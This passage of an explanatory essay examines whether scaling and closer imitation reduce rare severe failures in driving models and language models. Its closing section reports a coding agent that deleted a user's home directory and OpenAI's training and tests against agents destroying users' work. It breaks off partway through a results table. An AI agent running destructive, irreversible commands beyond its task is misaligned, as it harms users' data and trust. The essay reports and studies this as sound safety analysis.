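However, the study did not measure rare, severe events. A 30-second scenario counted as a failure if the car travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had, or if it caused a collision. The results give no separate figure for collisions and no measure of their severity. A car that waited too long at a junction counted the same as one that hit a cyclist, so the number of failures could drop even if the number of collisions did not.

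The training data can't have contained many severe crashes either, because they cover 5.6 million miles. At the national rates that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about 11 reported crashes and 0.06 deaths over that distance.

A power law plus a constant fitted the results better than a power law alone. Some constant is expected for log loss, because nobody can predict other drivers perfectly. For failures, a constant would mean that some remain no matter how much computing power the developer adds. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that the constants come mainly from the limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified inputs, all of which a developer could improve. They also caution that they tested too narrow a range of computing power to establish a power law for driving performance. Waymo doesn't rely on scale alone and also uses a separate path checker in its cars.

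### Rare examples among ordinary ones

One argument for pessimism concerns noise in training. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, consider a network trained on batches of n examples. Each example gives a gradient Y, and the parameters change according to the average gradient over the batch. A small share p of the examples are safety-critical. Liu and Feng write p as 10^(−r) and call r the rarity, so events that make up one example in a million have a rarity of 6.

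Suppose the gradients from ordinary examples average to zero. Replacing each of them with zero then leaves the expected gradient estimate unchanged but removes noise, because ordinary gradients don't cancel exactly in any one batch. By the theorem, the variance of the full estimate is at least 10^r times that of the filtered one, which means at least a million times for one-in-a-million events.

The proof of this factor also assumes that critical and ordinary examples have the same average squared gradient. Critical examples then contribute only a fraction p of the mean square, so filtering out the ordinary ones removes nearly all the variance.

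Only critical examples contribute to the average gradient, so it is proportional to p, the fraction of examples that are critical. With n examples, its random error is proportional to 1/√n without filtering and to √(p/n) with it. For the average to exceed the error, n has to be around 1/p² without filtering but only around 1/p with it. If one example in a million is critical, that is about a trillion examples without filtering and a million with it.

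The assumptions suit safety testing better than imitation. Ordinary traffic contains little information about how to provoke a crash, which is what the simulated vehicles in the previous section had to learn. But a model that imitates drivers learns from ordinary traffic how to steer, brake and keep its distance, and emergencies require all of these skills. Early in training, ordinary examples therefore contribute heavily to the average gradient, and the theorem's condition fails.

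Once the model predicts ordinary driving well, those contributions average out to nearly zero. But if it gives the recorded action a probability of 0.99, the gradient on that action's score is only −0.01, so the example also adds little noise. Liu and Feng justify their assumption about squared gradients by the random state of a network at the start of training. For imitation, then, that assumption is most plausible early in training, while the assumption that contributions average out is most plausible late. Liu and Feng note that neither has to hold exactly, but 10^r is not a reliable estimate of how much harder rarity makes imitation.

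They also note that methods for rebalancing data usually handle ratios of common to rare examples of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the ratios in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1. But they add that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, so models that generalise better might need far fewer rare examples.

### Noise from unpredictable drivers

Ordinary examples keep adding noise to the gradient if people's behaviour is unpredictable even to a perfect model. Suppose drivers at a fork go left half the time and right the other half. A perfect model gives each choice a probability of 0.5, yet every recorded choice still produces a gradient of +0.5 or −0.5.

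Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) base an argument on this kind of noise in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*. They work at Mobileye, which sells driving systems, and they end the article by pointing to the company's own way around the problem. Mobileye therefore has a commercial interest in showing that plain imitation scales badly, though readers can check the derivation.

They analyse a small network that learns from one example at a time. Nine examples in ten are of a common type whose correct label is a coin toss. The others are rare cases, each with a fixed label. Consider the direction in which the network's parameters must move to learn one rare case of probability p, over T training steps:

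- The signal is proportional to pT, because the case appears about pT times and pushes in the same direction each time.
- The noise is proportional to √(T/d). Common examples push at random, so their total effect grows only as √T, and it is spread over d input dimensions.
- The ratio of signal to noise is therefore p√(Td). For this to reach about 1, T must be at least around 1/(d·p²).

This is the earlier 1/p² divided by d. With d = 1,000, a case that makes up one example in 100,000 takes about 10 million steps to learn, during which it appears 100 times. A case that makes up one example in 10 million takes 100 billion steps and appears 10,000 times. If the case is more common than one in d, the formula gives less than one appearance, so this noise is not the obstacle.

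The result for all rare cases together depends on how quickly their frequencies fall with rank. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common case is proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1. A smaller β puts more of the total probability in very rare cases. If the network has learned every case up to rank i, the remaining cases have a total probability ε proportional to i^(1−β), and the next case to learn has a probability proportional to ε^(β/(β−1)). Substituting this into the formula for T shows that ε falls as T^(−(β−1)/(2β)).

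The table compares this with a network that has no such noise and learns each case after a fixed number of appearances. That network's exponent is twice as large.

| β | Exponent with noise | Data for a hundredfold reduction | Exponent without noise | Data for a hundredfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 10⁸ times | 0.5 | 10⁴ times |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 10¹² times | 0.33 | 10⁶ times |
| 1.25 | 0.1 | 10²⁰ times | 0.2 | 10¹⁰ times |

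A heavy tail is enough to make progress slow, and the noise then squares the amount of data needed.

The weak point of the argument is its assumption that rare cases have arbitrary labels, so the network can't learn anything about one case from the others or from common examples. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) provides evidence that language is different. It compared small language models trained on 10 million and 100 million words. The models trained on the larger collection better learned words that appeared equally often in both. In Mobileye's construction, the extra text would only have added noise and made those words harder to learn. But words share a grammar, which the surrounding text helps a model learn. The pessimistic result is more convincing for rare cases that have little in common with anything else in the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deep networks do even worse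 than their small one, but they don't prove or test this.

### The exponent attributed to Chinchilla

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also cite the "Chinchilla law" for language models, under which they say error falls with an exponent below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, reducing error a hundredfold would take 10²⁰ times as much data.

The original paper gives a different number. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and then a large one called Chinchilla. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, they estimated the log loss as

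L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed much of the data from a published chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their fit has an exponent of 0.366 for data.

| Exponent for data | Data for a tenfold reduction | Data for a hundredfold reduction |
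|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua) | 10 billion times | 10²⁰ times |
| 0.28 (Hoffmann and colleagues) | 3,700 times | 14 million times |
| 0.366 (Besiroglu and colleagues) | 540 times | 290,000 times |

Mobileye's figure may come from Kaplan and colleagues, whose exponent for data was about 0.095. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the two sets of exponents belong to different formulas. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula separates the loss that more data can remove from the loss that it can't. For a model of unlimited size, going from 100 billion to a trillion tokens almost halves the removable part, from 0.34 to 0.18 nats, but reduces the total loss by only 8%, from 2.03 to 1.87 nats. A power law without a constant, fitted to those two totals, would have an exponent of about 0.04.

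Correcting the exponent reduces the data needed for a hundredfold gain by a factor of at least seven trillion, but the amount is still unattainable. It is 14 million times the 1.4 trillion tokens used to train Chinchilla, or more than two billion tokens for every person alive. Such a long extrapolation is also unreliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to small training runs and tested it on larger ones, and the formula's predictions got worse as the difference in compute between the runs grew.

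None of these exponents describes rare errors, because each measures an average over all tokens, and contexts like Model A's live database sessions contribute almost nothing to that average.

### Rare manoeuvres

Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and measured error separately for common and less common situations. Each model predicted the car's path over three seconds, and the error was the distance between the end of the predicted path and the end of the recorded one. As the amount of training data increased, this error fell towards a constant, with an exponent of 0.41 for lane keeping, which made up 92% of the data, and 0.35 for lane changes, which made up 3%.

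For the smaller network, reducing the overall error by another 5% would take an estimated 273,000 more hours of driving. The fitted curve implies that unlimited data would reduce it by only about 7%. But that limit depends on the model. A larger network matched the smaller one's best overall error with about 3,000 hours. It needed 64% less data for lane keeping and 78% less for lane changes, so the larger model helped more with the rarer manoeuvre.

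A developer can also add examples of a particular situation. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, used up to 30,000 hours of driving divided into 23 kinds of scenario. The average distance between predicted and recorded paths fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.188, so doubling all the data would reduce it by about 12%. For two kinds of scenario that the model handled badly, they doubled the number of examples but kept the dataset the same size. The error in those scenarios fell by 10–17%, and quadrupling the examples reduced it by 23–33%.

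A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples thus helped about as much in those scenarios as doubling the whole dataset would help on average. This is a strong argument against collecting data indiscriminately, but targeted collection works only for situations that the developer has identified and can find more examples of. Lane changes are also far more common than serious crashes, and both studies measured distance from a recorded path, which does not measure harm.

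### Facts that appear only once

Making a language model larger can't reduce its error rate below a certain limit on arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that it can't work out from anything else it knows. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of examples that appear only once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next example is missing from the sample. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of new questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A calibrated model answers such questions about as often as its training text does, but it has to guess among 365 dates.

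Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N the number of training examples, and δ a measure of miscalibration. The theorem states that with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

With 100 million examples, 364 wrong dates and s = 20%, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% wrong. The paper also gives an example of a calibrated model with an error rate close to s, so this lower bound can't be much higher.

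Model size doesn't appear in the formula. More data helps only by reducing s, and does so slowly if the tail is heavy. If frequencies follow the power law above with β = 1.25, s falls with the noise-free exponent of 0.2, so ten times as much data reduces it by 37%.

The limit applies to calibrated models, so a model can avoid these errors if post-training teaches it to say "I don't know". It can also avoid them by looking the fact up. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), which gave the first version of the result, found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts that tend to appear more than once, or on systematic facts such as arithmetic.

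An agent's disasters can involve both kinds of fact. The fact that a certain command wipes a disk appears in thousands of documents, so a large model should have learned it. But the training data probably contain nothing about whether a particular company's storage volume holds live data. More pretraining won't supply that fact, so the agent has to check the volume.

The theorem can't give a rate for such disasters. With 364 wrong answers, the term 2/m alone is 0.55%, so the limit is zero or negative whenever s is smaller than that.

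### Larger models and rare knowledge

Measurements confirm that larger models know more rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 language models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. Some topics had millions of publications and others fewer than 50. An automated system checked whether each reference was real and its details correct. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve in

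a log P + b log S + c,

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy.

For Llama models in the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in model size raised the score by about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a tenfold drop in the number of publications on a topic lowered it by about 0.08. A model about 2.3 times as large could therefore make up for a topic ten times as rare. This is much more encouraging than a requirement that grows with the square of rarity. However, the scores cover only references that the models generated, which were probably the best known, so they may overstate how well the models recall a typical paper on an obscure topic.

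Earlier work also found that scale helps, but the gains were less encouraging. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a study in which accuracy on rare facts rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, so each further gain of ten percentage points required multiplying the size by the same factor. According to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), scale tends to help mainly with common facts, and rare ones often need disproportionately more data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites evidence that larger models still do significantly worse on rare facts than on common ones.

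Scale therefore reduces rare errors but has not removed them. This evidence concerns only knowledge, and an agent needs more than knowledge to avoid a disaster. For example, an agent may have learned that a command is destructive and still run it in the wrong place.

### When use grows faster than reliability

A steady fall in the error rate doesn't guarantee fewer disasters, because the expected number of disasters is the rate per use multiplied by the number of uses. If the rate falls as D^(−α), where D is the amount of data, and the data grows by a factor g, the expected number rises whenever use grows by a factor of more than g^α. With ten times as much data, that factor is 1.9 for α = 0.28 and 2.3 for α = 0.366.

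In the first section's example, a system that issued a billion commands a year wiped 1,000 databases. With the exponent of 0.28, a new model trained on ten times as much data would wipe databases at a 48% lower rate per command. If people then used it for ten billion commands a year, it would wipe about 5,200 databases. Even this estimate assumes that disasters become rarer as fast as the removable part of the average loss falls, which none of these studies measured.

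Suppose a fleet of cars learns from its own driving, so that its data and use are both proportional to the miles driven. The number of crashes then scales as miles to the power 1 − α, and falls only if α is greater than 1. With the lane-keeping exponent of 0.41, ten times as many miles would bring nearly four times as many crashes.

If each robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person and the robotaxi crashes less often, total crashes fall as the fleet grows, even if the fleet's own crashes rise. But when an agent runs commands that nobody would otherwise have run, it replaces no human errors, so every disaster it causes adds to the total.

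## Does closer imitation mean fewer crashes? Evidence from driving

Driving is the best place to test whether closer imitation makes a system safer, because researchers can measure both the imitation and the crashes. They usually measure imitation by path error, the distance between the path a model plans and the path a human driver took from the same position. This is an open-loop measure, since the model's plan never moves the car. To count crashes, they let the model drive, nearly always in a simulator.

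Imitation and safety sometimes improve together, as in Waymo's scaling study, where simulated failures fell along with prediction loss. But since 2018, several teams have found models that follow recorded drivers more closely than other models do, yet drive less safely.

### Synthetic collisions in ChauffeurNet

In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale trained a Waymo driving model on about 30 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving. The model received a simplified view of the road from above, so it didn't have to interpret camera images. With imitation alone it could follow lanes and stop at red lights, but it got stuck behind parked cars or hit them.

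Such a model can also reach a low path error through a shortcut. Its input includes the car's recent movements, and a recorded driver about to stop at a stop sign had already begun to brake. The model may learn to predict the stop from the braking and ignore the sign. When the model drives the car itself, there is no earlier braking to detect, so it never stops. To prevent this, Bansal and colleagues hid the past movements in half of the training examples.

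The recordings contained no collisions, so the researchers made some. They moved the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60°, and drew a smooth path back to the original route. Some of the altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road. The training loss then included a collision penalty,

(1/N) Σ B(x) O(x),

where the sum runs over the N pixels of the view from above. B(x) is the probability, according to the model, that the car will cover pixel x, and O(x) is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. A similar penalty applied to pixels off the road. Unlike log loss, this penalty rises only if the model puts probability on something the car could hit. Without the altered paths, it would have had little effect after the first rounds of training, because a model that predicts the recorded paths well rarely overlaps with anything.

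Imitation loss rewarded the model for copying the collisions in the altered paths, so the final version was trained without that loss on a random half of the examples. When the simulator placed a parked car in the way, this version hit it in 2 of 20 variations. All the other versions hit it about half the time, including one that had the penalties but kept the full imitation loss. In 20 tests that started the car off-centre on the approach to a curve, the final version always recovered and the plain imitation model never did.

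However, plain imitation had the lower path error on 10,000 recorded examples. The driving tests were small, and the final version wasn't better at everything. It twice tried to pass a slow car too aggressively and grazed the edge of the road.

### Imitation with a simple reward

Waymo's researchers later added reinforcement learning. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), the policy π practises in a simulator and learns to maximise, in outline,

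E[ Q(s, a) ] + λ E[ log π(a | s) ].

The first average is over actions that the policy itself takes. Q(s, a) is another network's estimate of the total future reward after action a in situation s. The second average is over the recorded drivers' actions, and is simply log loss with the sign reversed. The weight λ balances the two. (A further term keeps the policy's actions varied.)

The reward depends only on the car's distance from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, with a default margin of one metre for each. It therefore penalises near misses as well as collisions, and worked better than a reward that penalised only actual failures. The policy learns everything else about driving, such as when to give way, from the recordings.

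This division explains why the gain should be largest where data are scarce. In common situations, many recorded actions keep the policy close to what human drivers do, which is nearly always safe. In rare situations, few recordings constrain the policy, so the estimated reward has more influence on its action.

The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. The table shows the percentage of test segments in which each policy hit something or left the road, after training on the hardest 10% of segments. In closed-loop imitation, the policy learns to resemble human drivers while driving in the simulator. The last column gives the distance each policy covered compared with the human driver.

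| Training | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | General test set | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 88% |

The headline result of over 38% fewer failures compares failure rates of 2.59 and 4.21 on the hardest 1% of segments, a set of about 1,200. Compared with behaviour cloning, the reduction is 55%. On the general test set, the combined method failed slightly more often than closed-loop imitation, though the difference is about as large as the variation between training runs. The combined method also covered less of the route, but a small extra reward for progress recovered much of that distance without making the policy much less safe.

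Choosing the training data well helped about as much as the reward did. Training behaviour cloning on the hardest tenth of the data instead of all of it, with the same objective, cut its failure rate on the hardest segments from 9.74% to 5.79%, a reduction of 41%.

The failure rate counts a scrape and a serious crash equally. An examination of 80 failures, 40 from the combined method and 40 from closed-loop imitation, suggests that the reward mainly prevented milder ones. Side scrapes made up 8 of the 40 with the combined method and 16 with closed-loop imitation, and departures from the road made up 2 and 8. The car drove into another vehicle about equally often, in 7 and 8 cases. In 15 more of the combined method's failures, another vehicle hit the car. The other vehicles repeat their recorded movements and can't brake, so the simulator may produce crashes that real drivers would have avoided.

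In the more recent *RAD-2*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) keep imitation for proposing paths and use reinforcement learning mainly for choosing among them. They argue that imitation alone gives a planner no negative feedback on unrealistic paths. They train a second network in simulation to rank the candidates by how well the drive turns out, and report 56% fewer collisions than strong planners of the same type without this step.

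### Planning a turn and driving it

Even on ordinary manoeuvres, a model can plan well and still drive badly. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, collected 269 turns from three simulators that reconstruct real streets from recordings. Starting from positions that a human driver had reached, four leading models planned 86–95% of turns correctly. When the same models drove, they completed only 9–68% of turns, depending on the model and simulator, even though they were judged by a more lenient rule. The recorded human drivers completed 88–100%.

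The car most often failed by leaving the road or hitting something beside it. Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. The researchers traced many failures to small errors in the car's heading at the junction. They took 88 turns that three models normally completed and rotated the car by 4° at the entrance, towards the side on which each model was more sensitive. The models then failed 22 of the turns. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused only one failure in 176 runs.

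They also corrected the heading in the plans for 71 failed turns, typically by less than 2°. This rescued 36 of the turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued three. An error of 2° moves the car only 35 cm off course over ten metres, which hardly changes the average path error. But the car can leave the road if the model doesn't correct the error inside the junction.

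### Fewer collisions with a higher path error

In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) tried to improve planners by giving them examples of evasive driving to imitate. Their method takes a recorded street scene, puts another vehicle on a collision course with the car, and computes a path that avoids the collision by braking or swerving. They trained two planners on 100 such scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones, then tested each in 2,000 runs on NeuroNCAP, a separate crash-avoidance simulator.

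One planner, SparseDrive, chooses among a fixed set of path shapes, so the researchers added nine evasive shapes to its original 18. The other, UniAD, kept its original design. The table shows path errors measured three seconds ahead.

| | SparseDrive, before | SparseDrive, after | UniAD, before | UniAD, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path error, ordinary driving | 0.95 m | 1.62 m | 1.77 m | 1.73 m |
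| Path error, dangerous scenes | 1.97 m | 2.39 m | 16.77 m | 1.99 m |
| Collisions, oncoming vehicle | 69.0% | 50.6% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Collisions, stationary vehicle | 56.3% | 19.7% | 33.1% | 23.1% |
| Collisions, vehicle from the side | 32.8% | 14.4% | 76.8% | 78.4% |
| Collisions overall | 52.7% | 28.2% | 66.7% | 65.2% |

SparseDrive's collisions fell by nearly half, even though its path error rose on both kinds of scene. UniAD's path error on dangerous scenes fell by almost 90%, but it crashed nearly as often as before. Anyone choosing between versions of each planner by path error would have rejected the safer version of SparseDrive and greatly overestimated how much safer UniAD had become.

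Adding the extra path shapes without further training raised SparseDrive's collision rate to 57.0%, so the shapes alone don't explain its improvement. Theocharous and colleagues suggest that dedicated evasive shapes made the new examples easier for SparseDrive to use, but they didn't test this.

The 2,000 runs repeat 20 combinations of scenarios 100 times each, so they cover much less variety than 2,000 different combinations would. The researchers chose the version of SparseDrive with the best closed-loop performance, which may make the result look better than it is. The path errors on dangerous scenes come from just 20 scenes.

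### More imitation of human driving

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep to a lane and follow another car but can't turn at junctions. In a simulated test of 433 scenes, the original system scored zero in 247, usually because it crashed, left the road or left its route. Training on recorded human driving reduced the number of zeros to 91. The researchers then let the model drive in the simulator and gave it corrected paths for the situations it reached, which reduced the number to about 35.

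Beyond a certain point, more imitation of human drivers stopped helping. Training longer on recordings produced the lowest path error of its family of models, but it also added 18 scenes in which the car had an at-fault collision or left the road, the largest increase among four similar variants. The change in the overall score was too small to be conclusive, and most of these comparisons used only one training run.

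Copying the recorded driver in the practice scenes clearly lowered the score. When the car is in a position the human never reached, the recording shows a path from somewhere else, at another time and with the traffic in other places, so following it closely may be wrong.

The corrected paths mostly improved steering. The number of collisions with a vehicle in front stayed between 12 and 18 regardless of the training. When the researchers removed a fixed rule that limits the car's speed behind another vehicle, these collisions rose from 15 to 76, so the rule provided most of the protection against them. It used openpilot's original estimate of where the vehicle ahead was. The researchers never trained the model to slow down, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could also have learned to brake. They also used the 433 scenes to develop their method, and other vehicles in the simulator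 didn't react to the car.

### Practice in situations the model creates

Recordings of careful drivers also contain few of the dangerous moments that a less careful model gets into. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) measured this for SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, in the CARLA simulator. They used time to collision, roughly the time left before two road users would hit each other if they carried on as they were. Very short times to collision were much more common when SimLingo drove than in its training data, and collisions accounted for about 80% of its failed routes.

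The remedy was a version of DAgger, in which an expert supplies corrections for situations that the model reaches. An expert that drives well may still give poor corrections in those situations. The usual expert, a program called PDM-Lite, responds to danger mainly by braking along its planned route. When the researchers simulated its corrections just before a crash, about 30% still looked likely to end in a collision.

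Their own expert can also swerve, and it ignores road users that SimLingo's camera can't see. It takes over close to the last moment when a crash still seems avoidable. After training with this expert, the model's success rate rose from 67.3% to 73.5% on a standard set of short routes, and from 55% to 66% in unfamiliar scenarios. PDM-Lite drives better than the new expert, completing 92.3% of the short routes compared with 81.8%, but a model trained on its corrections completed only 66.7%. The choice of expert may not explain the whole difference, because the two training methods also differed in when the expert took over.

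*RoG-DAgger* has been tested only in the CARLA driving simulator. Its estimate of the last safe moment assumes that other road users won't react, so a real driver who brakes or swerves could make the estimate too early or too late.

### Five attempts on a test track

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, extended one such experiment to a real car. They began by simulating a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. After each round of training, they generated more examples at the difficulty levels where the model still failed. A rule-based expert supplied the correct response, which was to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle and brake if someone appeared.

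The table shows closed-loop results on 163 simulated test scenes. The first stage of training used fixed demonstrations, and the second used closed-loop driving.

| Model | Stage | Hit the pedestrian | Passed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Original | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| AutoVLA | After demonstrations | 74.9% | 22.7% |
| AutoVLA | After closed-loop training | 12.3% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Original | 43.6% | 15.3% |
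| ReCogDrive | After demonstrations | 9.8% | 42.9% |
| ReCogDrive | After closed-loop training | 4.9% | 85.9% |

The demonstrations reduced AutoVLA's error on recordings of ordinary driving by 13% and more than doubled the share of its plans that avoided the pedestrian, from 26% to 58%. But when it drove, it hit the pedestrian twice as often as before. ReCogDrive's error on ordinary driving rose by 3%, but its collisions fell by more than three-quarters.

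Collision rates can mislead too. A third model, LAW, originally never hit the pedestrian, but only because it hardly moved. Luo and colleagues therefore paired each scene with an identical one without a pedestrian. When they left these paired scenes out of ReCogDrive's training, the share of its plans that avoided the pedestrian rose from 75% to 94%, but the model braked so much that it made only a third as much progress in scenes without a pedestrian.

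On the test track, each version of ReCogDrive approached a pedestrian dummy five times. A passage counted as safe if the safety driver didn't have to brake. The original model passed safely once, the version trained on demonstrations four times, and the version with closed-loop training twice, though none of them stopped completely. The version trained on demonstrations was travelling more slowly than the original when the dummy appeared (2.9 metres per second compared with 4.0), so it had more time before the point of conflict (3.6 seconds compared with 1.9).

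Each model made only five attempts, so the difference between them could be chance. If the original and the version trained on demonstrations were equally safe, and five of their ten attempts succeeded, the version trained on demonstrations would still have at least four of the five successes about 10% of the time. The track result also reversed the simulator's ranking, in which closed-loop training had been clearly better. That reversal could be chance too, but it is a reason not to assume that even a closed-loop simulator ranks models correctly.

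### Training on near misses

*Imitation Is Not Enough* already used near misses through its distance-based reward. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues more generally that crash prediction must learn from crashes that didn't happen.

A University of Michigan team that includes Henry Liu combined crashes with near misses in training and published the results in Nature Communications in 2026. Near misses occur a thousand times more often than crashes in simulated testing, according to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*. Training on both improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% in tests at Mcity, the university's test facility. The paper's code is probably *Software for "Breaking through safety performance stagnation in autonomous vehicles with dense learning"* (2024), released by the university's traffic laboratory.

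Liu explains that training on one failure often causes another elsewhere, and that a near miss shows a manoeuvre that worked. Near misses are useful in reinforcement learning because a model learns little from runs that all receive the same penalty, and a near miss from a similar position gives it something to compare them with.

Using near misses could also reduce the amount of data needed. In Liu and Feng's argument from the previous section, the number of examples needed grows as 1/p or 1/p², where p is the share that are useful. If near misses were as informative as crashes, a thousandfold increase in p would reduce that number by a factor of between a thousand and a million. They are probably less informative, because some crashes happen without warning.

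The university's announcement doesn't define "safety performance" or give the baseline for the 90% or the number of tests. The figure could mean 90% fewer crashes or 90% more miles between crashes, which would cut the crash rate by only 47%. The result supports training on near misses but isn't enough to reliably estimate the benefit.

*RoG-DAgger* provides a clearer comparison. Its training examples include the two seconds before a collision as well as the recovery afterwards. Without the examples from before the expert took over, the success rate on short routes fell from 73.5% to 68.0%, barely above the original model's 67.3%.

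### What fleet records can show

Robotaxi fleets provide data on real crashes over many miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also reports a 96% lower rate of injury crashes at intersections. These large differences are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers where they operate.

Waymo's crash statistics don't show which part of the system is responsible for its safety record, because they compare the whole system with human drivers. The cars can look in every direction at once, don't get distracted and follow traffic rules consistently, and a separate system checks each planned path. To isolate the effect of a training objective, a company would have to run two versions of the same car that differed only in that objective.

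Such a trial would require billions of miles of driving. Waymo's comparison for Atlanta implies that human drivers there have about one crash with serious injuries per 4.5 million miles. With 91% fewer such crashes, a Waymo car would have one about every 50 million miles. If a new objective halved that rate, each version would have to drive about 47 times those 50 million miles, or 2.4 billion, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence. Waymo's entire fleet had driven about a tenth of that by March 2026.

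Reports of individual crashes are more detailed but have the same limitation. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a language model to extract data from 970 reports of autonomous-vehicle collisions in California, dated from October 2014 to March 2026. The largest group, with 266 reports, was rear-end crashes involving a stopped autonomous vehicle. A human driver might have stopped too, or might have kept moving and avoided the crash. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether closer imitation would have helped. The software also changed over those years, and calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven as well as the number of crashes.

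### When path error and safety move together

Path error is a good guide to safety while a model still lacks basic skills. A car that can't turn at a junction strays far from the human path and is likely to leave the road, so training on human driving improved openpilot on both measures. The measures can also improve together in competent models, as in Waymo's scaling study, as long as the models become more accurate in the situations where they fail.

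Closer imitation may not mean fewer crashes when most of the remaining error is harmless. Suppose one model always drives 30 cm from the recorded path, on the side with more room. Another follows the path exactly in 999 drives out of 1,000, but in the other drive it fails to stop for a pedestrian and ends up 30 metres past where the recorded driver stopped. Its average path error is 3 cm, a tenth of the first model's. A model that brakes where the recorded driver swerved can also be safe despite a large path error.

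Path error also stops tracking crashes when the model's own driving takes it outside the recordings. The error is then measured at positions the model may never occupy. AutoVLA's plans improved when they started from the expert's positions but got worse when they started from positions the model had reached itself.

Driving models can be made safer without abandoning imitation. CriticalScenes and RoG-DAgger still train models to copy a demonstrated path, but reduce failures by changing which situations the demonstrations cover. Their success weakens the case that the training loss must penalize crashes, at least for dangers that designers can simulate and know how to avoid. ChauffeurNet supports that case, because it kept hitting parked cars despite training on altered paths, until the researchers added penalties and relaxed the imitation loss.

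## Do trained language-model agents still make rare destructive errors?

A coding agent can go wrong in a single token, whereas a driving model usually goes wrong over several seconds, and a test can measure its error in metres. In December 2025, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lost most of the files on a Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis after it read the log. The agent had run a delete command that listed three project folders (`tests/`, `patches/` and `plan/`), which would have been routine to delete, and then `~/`, the user's home directory, which holds nearly all of a person's files.

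Log loss barely penalises a model for assigning a small probability to `~/` at that point. But developers also post-train their coding agents, and post-training can penalise such errors.

### Training agents to leave other people's work alone

OpenAI describes this training in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) warns that an ordinary request, such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch", can lead to a command that permanently deletes files or damages a project's history. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models, which work as coding agents, were more likely to try something destructive when they came across edits the user had made while they were working. It therefore added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning that made edits conflicting with the agent's work, and it rewarded the agent for not reverting them.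 It also added instructions to the command-line version of Codex telling the agent to resolve such conflicts with the user before continuing.

Cleaning up is harder because the agent must track who changed what. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company trained the model to undo its own changes after a long run while leaving the simulated user's work alone.

OpenAI tests for destructive actions by planting a user's changes and data in the agent's workspace and checking whether they survive the task. The table gives the avoidance score, where 1 is best, and a stricter score that also requires the agent to complete the task correctly. The first five figures come from a copy of OpenAI's results on the website OwnYourAI, and the rest from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

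| Model | Avoidance | Avoidance and correct result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | |
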